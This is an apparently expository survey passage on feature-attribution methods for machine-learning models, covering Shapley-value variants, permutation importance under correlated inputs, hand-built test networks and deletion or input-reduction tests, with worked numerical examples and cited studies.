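SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On some of the tabular datasets, three local methods did much better: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and a version of LIME that adds a little noise to the input instead of switching parts of it off. On images, every method was near chance.

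SHAP did poorly on the first task partly because of the rule the experiment used. Even in a linear model, an input's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so the score is negative for anyone who is below average on an input that raises the model's output, such as the applicant earning 40,000. A user could correct for this in a linear model by taking the average into account, but the experiment's rule doesn't. This may also be why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the replacement was each input's minimum rather than zero, which was the average after rescaling. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the score then has the same sign as the coefficient. The experiment is still a fair test of how these methods are used, since Bilodeau and colleagues took the rule from published applications. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because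 it allows any rule.

The image results are harder to interpret because the test changed one pixel at a time by a small amount, which seldom affects an image classifier's output much, and because SHAP's scores came from an approximation that hides groups of pixels.

### What the theorem leaves open

The bound assumes that the user knows little about the model. If the bank had trained its network so that more income could never lower the score, network B would be impossible, and the user would know the direction of income's effect without any attribution. The theorem covers only the marginal version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but have not proved one.

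The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear. The gradient falls outside it and provably succeeds where SHAP can fail. In a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient always separates models whose output barely moves from models whose output moves by at least twice as much. Leave-one-out is also outside the theorem, because its scores need not add up to the full difference, but it fails on the same counterexample, giving −20 for both bank networks when the replacement income is 60,000.

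As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the network at the changed inputs the user cares about. They established the true behaviour in their experiments the same way, so their results count against a particular way of summarising perturbations, not against perturbing inputs. A user who wants to know whether a raise of 2,000 euros would help can enter 42,000 and look at the score.

They also work out how many runs such a search needs. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, and the user wants to detect any response of size $\varepsilon$ when $p$ inputs each increase by up to $\delta$. The user runs the network at $n$ random points in that range and reports a response if any output exceeds its original level. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real response with probability

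$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting a response to one input. For ten inputs that may change together, a 90% chance of detection requires about 22,000 runs (the paper's figure is roughly 20,000).

The formula assumes that the response peaks away from the edges of the range. If the peak is in a corner, the region where a run would detect it can be $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times smaller, and random sampling would need about 22 million runs. A regular grid with three values per input, at one-sixth, one-half and five-sixths of the range, catches every such response. It takes three runs for one input and $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ for ten. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no strategy avoids exponential growth in the worst case, so direct testing works best for questions about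 a few inputs.

### Marginal or conditional replacement

If a tester changes the income to 42,000 but not the tax figure, the inputs describe an applicant who cannot exist under a flat tax. Researchers disagree about whether testers should use such inputs, and the dispute has mainly been about Shapley values.

The smallest useful example is a model that ignores one of its inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Let both inputs be standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and let both equal 1 in the case we want to explain. Under marginal replacement, a removed input averages 0. Under conditional replacement, it averages 0.9, because the input we kept equals 1.

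| Inputs kept | Marginal output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The inputs can be restored in two orders. With marginal replacement, $x_1$ adds 1 in both orders and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). With conditional replacement, $x_1$ adds 1 if restored first and 0.1 if restored second, which averages to 0.55. Input $x_2$ adds 0.9 if restored first and 0 if restored second, which averages to 0.45. The conditional Shapley values are therefore (0.55, 0.45), so $x_2$ gets nearly half the credit even though the model ignores it.

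Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. When a tester changes one input, the others stay the same, so the missing inputs should keep their usual distribution. Using the notation of causal inference, which distinguishes observing that $x_2$ is 1 from setting it to 1, they show that setting an input leads to the marginal formula. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones only as an approximation, so on this view the software computed the correct quantity despite the error in the theory. Later researchers tried to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

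In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional Shapley values. They object that marginal replacement creates off-distribution inputs, and warn that a developer can exploit these. They trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks.

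The marginal value of zero fairly describes the second network, if the penalty worked as intended, because changing the sex field would hardly affect its output. But it is poor evidence that the network treats men and women alike, since its decisions were almost the same as before. The conditional value shows that those decisions still carry information about sex. It doesn't show that anyone hid something, because in the example above $x_2$ gets a conditional value of 0.45 even though the model never used it.

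Frye and colleagues also showed that if a model predicts the true probabilities perfectly, its conditional output for a set of inputs is the probability of the outcome given those inputs. They checked this with a survey of drug use, training a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those inputs and measured the average gain in accuracy from adding each drug. The conditional Shapley values of the original forest agreed with these gains. So for an accurate model, conditional values describe predictive information in the data, and therefore cannot distinguish the bank's income-only network from its tax-only one.

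Chen and colleagues, who think the choice between conditional and marginal Shapley values depends on the application, tested a case where the user wants predictive information. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. Ranking such a model's inputs by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking them by marginal values. But they got similar results from marginal values by fitting a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated genes. This took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

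Shapley values have drawbacks besides computing time. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects to both the marginal and conditional versions, because the marginal one runs the model on off-distribution inputs and the conditional one needs an extra model of how the inputs relate. Errors in that extra model affect the scores.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which accounts for how changing one input would change the others in the real world. In the example, if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 raises $x_1$ to 0.9 on average, and the values are (0.55, 0.45) again. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_2$ doesn't change $x_1$, and the values are (1, 0). This version is useful for someone who wants to know what would happen if a person's circumstances were changed, but the tester has to know which inputs cause which.

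In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) score an input over a whole dataset with a method meant to avoid the drawbacks of both the marginal and the conditional versions. They measure the effects of many small changes close to real data points, add up these effects along paths through the data, and take the variance of the result. An input that the model ignores scores zero, and an important input keeps its score when it correlates with another.

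To achieve this, they dropped the requirement that scores add up to the variance of the output. Their example is $f = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, with equal coefficients and strongly negatively correlated inputs. The output hardly varies, so scores that had to add up to its variance would be near zero for both inputs, though the model depends on both. Small steps solve the extrapolation problem only when one input can vary at least slightly while the others stay fixed. Under an exact flat tax, changing the tax figure by even one euro without changing income creates an impossible applicant.

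### Inputs that cannot change the decision

Some critics reject Shapley values even when the inputs are independent and the choice of replacement makes no difference. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define relevance logically. They consider sets of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other inputs take, and from which no input can be dropped without losing that guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets and irrelevant otherwise.

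One of their examples has three inputs that are each 0 or 1. If $x_1$ is 1, the output copies $x_2$, and if $x_1$ is 0, it copies $x_3$. For the case (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The only minimal set of inputs that guarantees this output when fixed is $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. When all eight combinations are equally likely, the formula gives Shapley values of (−0.25, −0.375, 0.125). $x_3$ gets a nonzero score because the Shapley value also averages over cases where $x_1$ is 0, and in those cases $x_3$ determines the output.

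In that example the irrelevant input still has the smallest score, but the order can also reverse. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) claims to prove that, for functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs, irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones. To see how, take a function with two such inputs and a numerical output. The output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it is 4 if $x_2 = 0$ and 0 if $x_2 = 1$. At (1, 1), the value of $x_1$ guarantees the output, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. The average output is 1.5 with nothing fixed, 1 with $x_1$ fixed, 0.5 with $x_2$ fixed and 1 with both fixed. Fixing $x_1$ lowers the average by 0.5 if it comes first and raises it by 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is −0.5, which is larger in absolute value.

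*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations. It argues that the flaw comes from counting every set of inputs, as game theory counts every group of players, even though some sets should not count when explaining a decision.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that the scores in the two-input example are correct for what they measure. They account for the difference between this output and the average of 1.5, and learning that $x_2 = 1$ lowers the expected output by a full point. The logical definition instead concerns what guarantees the decision. But a defender who replies this way concedes the critics' practical point that someone who reads the ranking as a list of what could change this decision would look at the wrong input.

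Another objection is that the logical definition also depends on impossible cases. A set of inputs guarantees a decision only if the decision holds for every combination of values of the other inputs, including combinations that no applicant could have. An input can therefore count as relevant because of how the network treats applicants who cannot exist.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers two other possible criticisms. The first is that the results might change if only the smallest guaranteeing sets counted. The paper responds that this would make no difference because most of the examples have a single such set. The second is that different definitions of the Shapley value exist. The paper responds that it uses the well-established one from Lundberg and Lee and later work.

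For a single case, leave-one-out partly agrees with the logical definition. At (1, 0, 1) in the three-input example, flipping $x_1$ or $x_2$ changes the output and flipping $x_3$ does not. At (1, 1, 1), $x_1$ is relevant by the logical definition, but flipping it changes nothing because $x_2$ and $x_3$ are equal. Detecting its relevance requires searching over combinations of inputs, and Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that listing every guaranteeing set is difficult for complex models.

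## Experiments where the true dependence is known

Nobody knows for certain which inputs a real bank's network relies on, but researchers can build artificial cases where the answer is known. One way is to write a formula, generate data from it, train a network on the data, and check whether an explanation ranks the inputs as the formula does. However, the network may not have learned the formula, in which case an explanation that describes the network correctly will score badly. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the network's weights by hand, so that they know what it computes, but a hand-built network may not behave like a trained one.

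### Ecologists' tests on simulated data

A 2003 review in *Ecological Modelling* compared eight ways of measuring how important each input is to a neural network, using a real data set for which the inputs' true importance was unknown. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, ran a new comparison on simulated data with numerical relationships they chose. The rankings from a method that uses the network's connection weights had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true rankings. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and identified only the first few important inputs or none.

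The winning method does not perturb anything. In a network with one layer of hidden units between the inputs and the output, it multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products:

$$C_i = \sum_h w_{ih}\, v_h$$

Here $w_{ih}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $h$, and $v_h$ is the weight from $h$ to the output. Garson's algorithm also uses the weights but ignores their signs. It came last, although ecologists used it more than any other method.

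Ecologists also used perturbation methods. Franceschini (2019) describes three: moving one input through its range while the others stay fixed (the profile method), changing each input by a set amount, and computing the gradient. Only connection weights scored above 0.74 in the comparison, so no perturbation method did. Franceschini warns that all three can give inputs values unlikely in nature.

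The connection-weight method gives wrong scores for some networks, though. If two hidden units compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$ and the network adds their outputs, the result is $|x|$, which depends on $x$. But the products of the weights along the two paths are 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so $x$ scores zero. Garson's algorithm correctly gives $x$ credit here, but it also does so when both units compute $\max(0, x)$ and the network subtracts one from the other, which makes the output always zero. Replacing $x$ with another value and running the network again gives the right answer in both cases, unless the replacement in the first case happens to be $-x$.

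Later studies challenged the 2004 finding that connection weights was the best method and Garson's the worst. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, tested a perturbation method that randomises each input in turn and measures the loss of predictive ability. On simulated data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships, it ranked the inputs correctly in every data set and did at least as well as connection weights. Fischer (2015) argued that most earlier comparisons shared a set of methodological flaws, and found Garson's method preferable to connection weights in every sample of a new simulation. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* (2024) still used connection weights to find genes that matter for blood pressure, but acknowledged that no method of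 this kind is a gold standard.

These results could be consistent with each other. If every input in the simulated formula pushes the output in only one direction, the signed products are unlikely to cancel, and connection weights should do well. In a formula with peaks or U-shapes, the products can cancel, as they did for $|x|$. Both Olden and colleagues and Kemp and colleagues also built the true dependence into the data, so their scores depend partly on how well the networks learned it.

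### Ten inputs, two of them correlated

Hooker and Mentch designed a simulation to isolate the effect of correlation on shuffling, in the paper they later retitled *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*. It has ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + 0 \cdot X_6 + 0.5X_7 + 0.8X_8 + 1.2X_9 + 1.5X_{10} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The inputs are independent, except that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0 in one version and 0.9 in the other. Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 observations, trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network on them, and computed permutation importance for each input.

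$X_1$ to $X_5$ should rank equally according to their coefficients. With a correlation of 0.9, however, shuffling ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above the other three in the forests and neural networks, but not in the linear models.

The linear model is the easiest to explain. In Hooker and Mentch's formula for linear models, an input's average score under shuffling depends on its coefficient and spread but not on its correlation with other inputs. Shuffling $X_1$ creates rows unlike any in the training data, such as one with $X_1 = 0.1$ and $X_2 = 0.9$. But the true relationship is also linear, so the model extrapolates correctly to those rows.

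For the other two kinds of model, Hooker and Mentch used a smaller example with two correlated inputs and a target of $X_1$ plus noise, so $X_2$ has no effect. They trained 100 random forests on it. Each tree sorts a case into a group of training cases by questions such as "is $X_1$ above 0.4?", and predicts the group's average. Because the two inputs nearly always agree in the training data, a question about $X_2$ sorts the cases almost as well as one about $X_1$, and the trees contain a mixture of both. For the impossible row, a tree with questions only about $X_1$ would predict about 0.1, and one with questions only about $X_2$ about 0.9. An equal mixture would average 0.5, although the true answer is 0.1. Shuffling $X_2$ therefore changes the forest's predictions.

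This explains why a useless input gets credit, but not why both inputs gain in the ten-input version, where they have equal effects. Because forests predict group averages, they flatten the effect of each input, especially near the ends of its range. The more often the trees split on an input, the less they flatten its effect. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ rise together, $Y$ rises by nearly 2 per unit, which is a stronger signal than even $X_{10}$ gives. The trees therefore split on the pair more often and flatten its effect less than that of $X_3$.

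Neural networks overrate the pair for a different reason. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks with 20 hidden units each on the two-input example and compared their outputs across the whole square. The outputs differed from one another much more in the corners, where there were no data, than near the training data. Random errors in the corners always raise the permutation score, even if they are as often too high as too low, because the score uses squared error. If a network's outputs on shuffled rows are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the errors add $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the score. An input with a coefficient of 1, which should score 0.167 per row, would then score 0.257. That is higher than the 0.240 that $X_9$ should get with a coefficient of 1.2.

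Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-input simulation 50 times in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. With a correlation of 0.9, shuffling inflated the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the forests, but in the neural networks the scores stayed close to those for independent inputs. The networks' average squared error on new data was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, so they had learned the formula almost perfectly within the range of the data. They apparently extrapolated well too, which a low error on realistic inputs doesn't guarantee. Shuffling therefore doesn't inflate scores in every neural network, and a tester has to check how a particular network behaves on the shuffled rows to know whether its scores are affected.

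In both studies, "overrates" means relative to the formula that generated the data. The forest in the two-input example does change its output when $X_2$ changes, so shuffling describes the forest's function correctly. It would be wrong to read the score as a fact about the data, or to assume that $X_2$ has the same effect on realistic cases.

### Remedies and what they cost

Hooker and Mentch recommend replacing ordinary shuffling with one of four measures:

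- Draw new values for the input that fit the row's other inputs, and measure how much the error grows.
- Drop the input, train a new model, and compare the errors of the two models.
- Shuffle the input in the training data, then train a new model.
- Draw new training values that fit the other inputs, then train a new model.

Hooker and Mentch tried all four measures on ten simulated data sets of 200 rows each. Apart from random variation, the measures ranked the inputs in the same order for linear models, forests and neural networks, and all of them gave $X_1$ and $X_2$ less importance when the two were correlated. The measures require at least one extra model per input, either a retrained version of the original or a model that predicts the input from the others. In the simulation, Hooker and Mentch could calculate exactly how $X_1$ depends on $X_2$, but this is rarely possible with real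 data.

On hourly records from a bicycle-sharing scheme, temperature ranked as important to the predictions of a forest of decision trees when inputs were shuffled without retraining, but ranked low when the forest was retrained after shuffling. The true dependence is unknown for these records, and the two measures need not agree, because a retrained forest can replace temperature with other inputs that carry similar information.

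Borgonovo and colleagues propose three further methods, none of which retrains the network. The first modifies an idea of Fisher's, which is to predict an input from the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. Doing this directly can still produce values outside the input's possible range. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore convert each input's values to ranks, and the ranks to scores on a bell curve, before they start:

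1. Predict the input's score from the scores of the other inputs.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score, and shuffle these differences between rows.
3. Add each shuffled difference to the prediction for its new row.
4. Convert the result back to the input's original units.

The last step can only return values within the range of the data. Borgonovo and colleagues also prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between the inputs follows a Gaussian copula, meaning that the converted scores are jointly normal. This condition suits smooth, continuous inputs better than yes-or-no columns like pregnancy. The method requires one regression for each input.

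Their second method replaces the regression with knockoffs, which are artificial inputs designed to depend on the other inputs in the same way as the originals. It has a similar guarantee under the same assumption.

The third method divides the input's range into a grid, moves each row's value from one edge of its grid cell to the other, and measures the change in output. Borgonovo and colleagues define two scores from these changes. The first averages the squared changes, so it depends heavily on the grid. With a coefficient of 1 and a range from 0 to 1, it is 0.005 for ten cells and 0.00005 for a hundred. In their simulation, its values and ranking were both far from the truth as they define it. The second divides each change by the cell's width before squaring and averaging, then multiplies the resulting average squared slope by the ratio of the input's variance to the output's. Plots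 of accumulated local effects use the same steps, so anyone who already draws them can compute both scores without extra runs.

The table shows the main methods' results for the ten-input simulation with a correlation of 0.9. The results are calculated per row for a linear model that has learned the formula exactly. The coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_3$ are both 1, and the coefficient of $X_7$ is 0.5.

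| Method | Extra work | $X_1$ | $X_3$ | $X_7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | none | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| Replacement that fits the other inputs | a model of each input | 0.034 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| Dropping the input and retraining | a training run for each input | 0.017 | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| Average squared slope | small steps on a grid | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.022 |

The second and third rows put $X_1$ below $X_7$, although $X_1$ has twice the coefficient. Borgonovo and colleagues treat the second row as the ground truth (their own estimate for $X_1$ is 0.033). They define an input's importance as the variation left in the output when every other input is known, and little is left for $X_1$ once $X_2$ is known. By that standard, ordinary shuffling is wrong even for a linear model that has recovered every coefficient. But the first and last rows, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ tie, are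 better for judging how the model's output would respond to a change in $X_1$ alone.

Zhu and Apley think underrating correlated inputs is just as serious as extrapolating, especially if people could later control those inputs separately and so break the correlation. In their own simulations, accumulated local effects gave rankings close to those from ordinary shuffling when the model extrapolated well. When it extrapolated badly, accumulated local effects matched the known answer better than shuffling did.

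Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that their measures shrink the scores of correlated inputs. For nonlinear models, the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together and retrain. In the simulation, dropping $X_1$ alone raises the linear model's squared error by 0.017, but dropping $X_1$ and $X_2$ together raises it by about 0.315, which is 18 times as much and more than the 0.188 from dropping $X_{10}$. No combination of the single-input scores would show this. But testing every pair takes many training runs, since 10 inputs form 45 pairs and 30 inputs form 435.

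Extrapolation can also be severe in linear regression. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms, which multiply pairs of inputs, to the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records of house prices with 13 inputs each. The regression explained about 92% of the variation in prices that were not used to fit it. Shuffling the column for land zoned for large plots raised its squared error by about 220. Guessing the average price for every record would give an error of only about 84, so the predictions for the shuffled rows were far off. The rank-based method gave the same input a score of 0.72.

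SHAP also had problems with this regression. For one record with a price of 8.8 thousand dollars, it gave the tax rate a score of 448, and some of the altered inputs behind that score led to a predicted price of about minus one million dollars. These numbers accurately describe the formula, but they are useless to someone who wants to know what affects prices in Boston.

With knockoffs, the zoning input scored 54, which is 75 times its score from the rank-based method. The two methods should give about the same score if the model predicts well and the Gaussian-copula assumption holds. The gap suggests that the assumption fails for these data, so a tester can't take either score as the corrected importance. Restricting the shuffling changed the forest's scores much less than the regression's, even though the forest's scores were the inflated ones in the ten-input simulation. For the neural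 network, the highway-access input scored about 300% higher with ordinary shuffling than with the rank-based method, but highway access and the tax rate ranked highest with both.

### Planted clues and hand-built networks

Researchers often try to establish what an image classifier relies on by designing images in which certain features determine the label, then training a network on them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) count *Do feature attribution methods correctly attribute features?* (Zhou and colleagues, 2022) among the studies that use this approach. They object that training does not guarantee that a network will use all the designed features and nothing else. To demonstrate this, they designed images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label. A network trained on these images classified every training example correctly but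 used only the objects at the edge. A researcher who assumed that the network also used the centre would have judged a faithful explanation to be wrong.

The objection is strongest when several clues carry the same information. Suppose instead that a researcher assigns labels to photographs at random and then adds one small mark to each that reveals its label. A network that classifies new photographs prepared this way well must be using the mark, because nothing else in them helps. The researcher can therefore reject an explanation that leaves out the mark entirely, but can't tell how much credit each part of the mark deserves, since the network may use all of it or only a corner.

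Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the weights themselves. Their main network looks at an image with patches of several colours on a plain background and reports which patch colour covers the most pixels. It recognises colours with ordinary network units. To detect the value 5, for example, one group of units outputs 1 when the value is above 4, another outputs 1 when it is above 5, and subtracting the second from the first leaves 1 only at exactly 5. Three such detectors check a pixel's red, green and blue values:

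$$C(r,g,b) = \max\big(0,\; I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

This equals 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour and turn the counts into probabilities. A pixel of the winning colour therefore raises that colour's probability, a pixel of a rival colour lowers it, and a background pixel has no effect. One version of the network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, roughly half as many as a small standard image classifier.

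Zhang and colleagues scored each attribution method by how well its map matched the relevant pixels. Precision is the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, recall is the share of relevant pixels that the map recovers, and the $F_1$ score combines the two. They set the pass mark at 0.5.

Occlusion, which covers parts of the image, passed only when the cover had the exact background colour, RGB (20, 20, 20). It failed with black, (0, 0, 0), which is a common default and looks almost the same. Integrated Gradients also passed with the background colour and failed with black. The wrong colour mainly lowered precision, because irrelevant pixels received credit. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues can make the network respond erratically to colours outside its design, as a trained network might. Covering a background pixel with black would then change the output even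 though the original pixel had no effect. In a photograph, nobody knows which replacement would avoid this problem, or whether any would.

LIME switches groups of pixels on and off, so its result depended on how an image-segmentation program had grouped them. It failed with one program and passed with two others, and with one of those, SAM, it passed even when the pass mark was raised to 0.6. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong. It passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs of the effects and failed when they scored positive and negative effects separately.

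Failing this test on one network disproves the claim that a method works for all networks of that type, but passing it on one network proves little about others. The test also doesn't cover redundant inputs, because adding or removing any relevant pixel always changes the output. Removing inputs one at a time therefore can't fail here the way it did when income and tax could substitute for each other.

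Researchers can also use the hand-built network to evaluate the tests they use to grade attribution methods. Three common tests perturb the image and check whether the output changes as the attribution scores predict. Insertion adds pixels in order of their scores, deletion removes them in that order, and Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with their total score. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by each test and calculated the rank correlation with the ranking from the answer key, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They did this for a version of the network that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that reacts to them unpredictably.

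| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three tests agreed less with the answer key when the network reacted to unfamiliar colours, and insertion barely agreed with it at all. Because the rest of the design stayed the same, the drop measures the effect of off-distribution inputs. Some researchers retrain a classifier after deleting pixels because of this effect. Off-distribution inputs can't fully explain the disagreement, since insertion reached only 0.42 even without them. The size of the drop also depends on how erratic Zhang and colleagues made the network, so we can't infer from it how large the effect is in a trained classifier. Models can also be built to behave differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones.

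## Deletion tests on image and text classifiers

Zhang and colleagues set their network's weights by hand, so they knew what it relied on and could check attribution scores against that. Nobody has this knowledge for a classifier that learned from a million photographs, and attribution methods often give conflicting results for such a classifier. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

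Researchers therefore evaluate the scores with a deletion test. If the network relies on the highest-scoring pixels or words, removing them should lower its output more than removing others would.

### Curves and scores

Suppose a method has scored every input in one case. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ inputs with the highest scores and $\bar T_k$ the rest. The deletion curve shows the output after the tester removes the top $k$ inputs, and the insertion curve shows the output when only the top $k$ are present:

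$$\text{del}(k) = F(x_{\bar T_k}), \qquad \text{ins}(k) = F(x_{T_k})$$

Explanations are usually scored by the average height of the curve. A good explanation should have a low deletion curve, because the output falls early, and a high insertion curve, because the output recovers early.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) credits an early version of the deletion test to Samek and colleagues. Testers can remove either the most relevant or the least relevant inputs first. Removing the least relevant first gives the insertion curve in reverse if the replacement values are the same, because the most relevant inputs remain.

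The three-input function from earlier, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.3x_3$, shows how the grades behave when all inputs equal 1 and the tester replaces removed inputs with 0. Leave-one-out gave scores of (0, 0, 0.3), and the Shapley values were (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). Ties go to the lower-numbered input.

| Order, highest score first | Outputs during deletion | Average | Outputs during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
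| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ (leave-one-out) | 1.3, 1, 1, 0 | 0.825 | 0, 0.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 0.725 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ (Shapley) | 1.3, 1.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.725 | 0, 1, 1, 1.3 | 0.825 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1.3, 1.3, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0, 1, 1.3, 1.3 | 0.9 |

The order in the last row gets the best possible insertion grade and the worst possible deletion grade. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are redundant, an order gets a better insertion grade if it separates them and a better deletion grade if it puts them together at the top.

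For text, researchers often grade a selected set of words $R$ instead of a full ranking, using two scores:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - F(x_{\bar R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - F(x_R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the tester removes the selected words, so it should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only those words, so despite its name it should be low. In the example, selecting $x_1$ alone gives a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.3. Adding $x_2$ raises comprehensiveness to 1 and leaves sufficiency at 0.3. Both scores are for classifiers, but researchers have adapted them to models that generate text.

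### Grading one perturbation with another

A leave-one-out score is defined as the effect of removing one input, so no method can beat leave-one-out on a test that removes a single input and uses the same replacement value. In the table, leave-one-out has the lowest output after one deletion, 1 against 1.3 for the other orders, but this is not evidence that its scores are faithful in any wider sense.

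A deletion test can also miss an explanation method's mistake when both use the same replacement value. Suppose a classifier recognises elephants by their grey skin. Covering the skin with a grey patch hardly changes the image, so a method that covers patches in grey gives the skin a low score. A deletion test that uses the same grey then confirms the score. In *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) describe this bias and argue that explanation methods have come to reflect the biases of the benchmarks.

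Fel and colleagues prefer to grade an explanation by robustness, meaning that small changes should easily overturn the decision when made to the important inputs, but not when made to the others. Their method, EVA, computes guaranteed limits on the output over every change up to a chosen size. Sampling can't do this, since an image divided into 64 segments has more than $10^{19}$ on-off combinations. But they also prove that, under certain assumptions, EVA selects the best possible inputs for one of these robustness grades. The evaluation is therefore still circular, though it uses small adversarial changes instead of grey patches.

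A deletion test is more informative when its perturbations differ from the ones that produced the scores, for example when leave-one-out scores are tested by removing twenty inputs together. But removing twenty inputs also moves the example further from the training data.

### Removing words until almost nothing is left

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied the words that get low importance scores in an explanation. Their procedure, input reduction, removes the lowest-scoring word, scores the remaining words again, and repeats while the network's prediction stays the same. They estimated each word's leave-one-out score from the gradient, and they report that this selects the same words as actually removing each one. They also explored several removal paths at once to find the shortest input that kept the prediction.

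The experiments used networks for three tasks. In SQuAD, the network answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a second. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. The procedure shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI.

The procedure reduced the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The network still selected the right phrase, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

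For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the network had classified correctly. They gave the full versions to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. The table gives the workers' accuracy on these examples and the average lengths for the whole validation sets. SQuAD accuracy is an F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

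| Task | Words before | Words after | Human accuracy, full (%) | Human accuracy, reduced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 11.5 | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 7.5 (all SNLI) | 1.5 (all SNLI) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | | | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 6.2 | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The network gave the same, correct answer for both versions every time. Human accuracy barely fell in the neutral row, but this may only be because people call a fragment neutral when they can't make sense of it. In another comparison, workers saw the original alongside two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one with words removed at random. They preferred the input reduction version 42% to 62% of the time, depending on the task.

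These results may mean that the network really does use the leftover words and classifies for different reasons than people do. SNLI provides some evidence for this. When Feng and colleagues gave 50 reduced examples from each class to a network with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three classes. The two networks had probably learned some of the same associations from the data. SNLI is known to contain such shortcuts, because a model can learn to classify the second sentence without being given the first.

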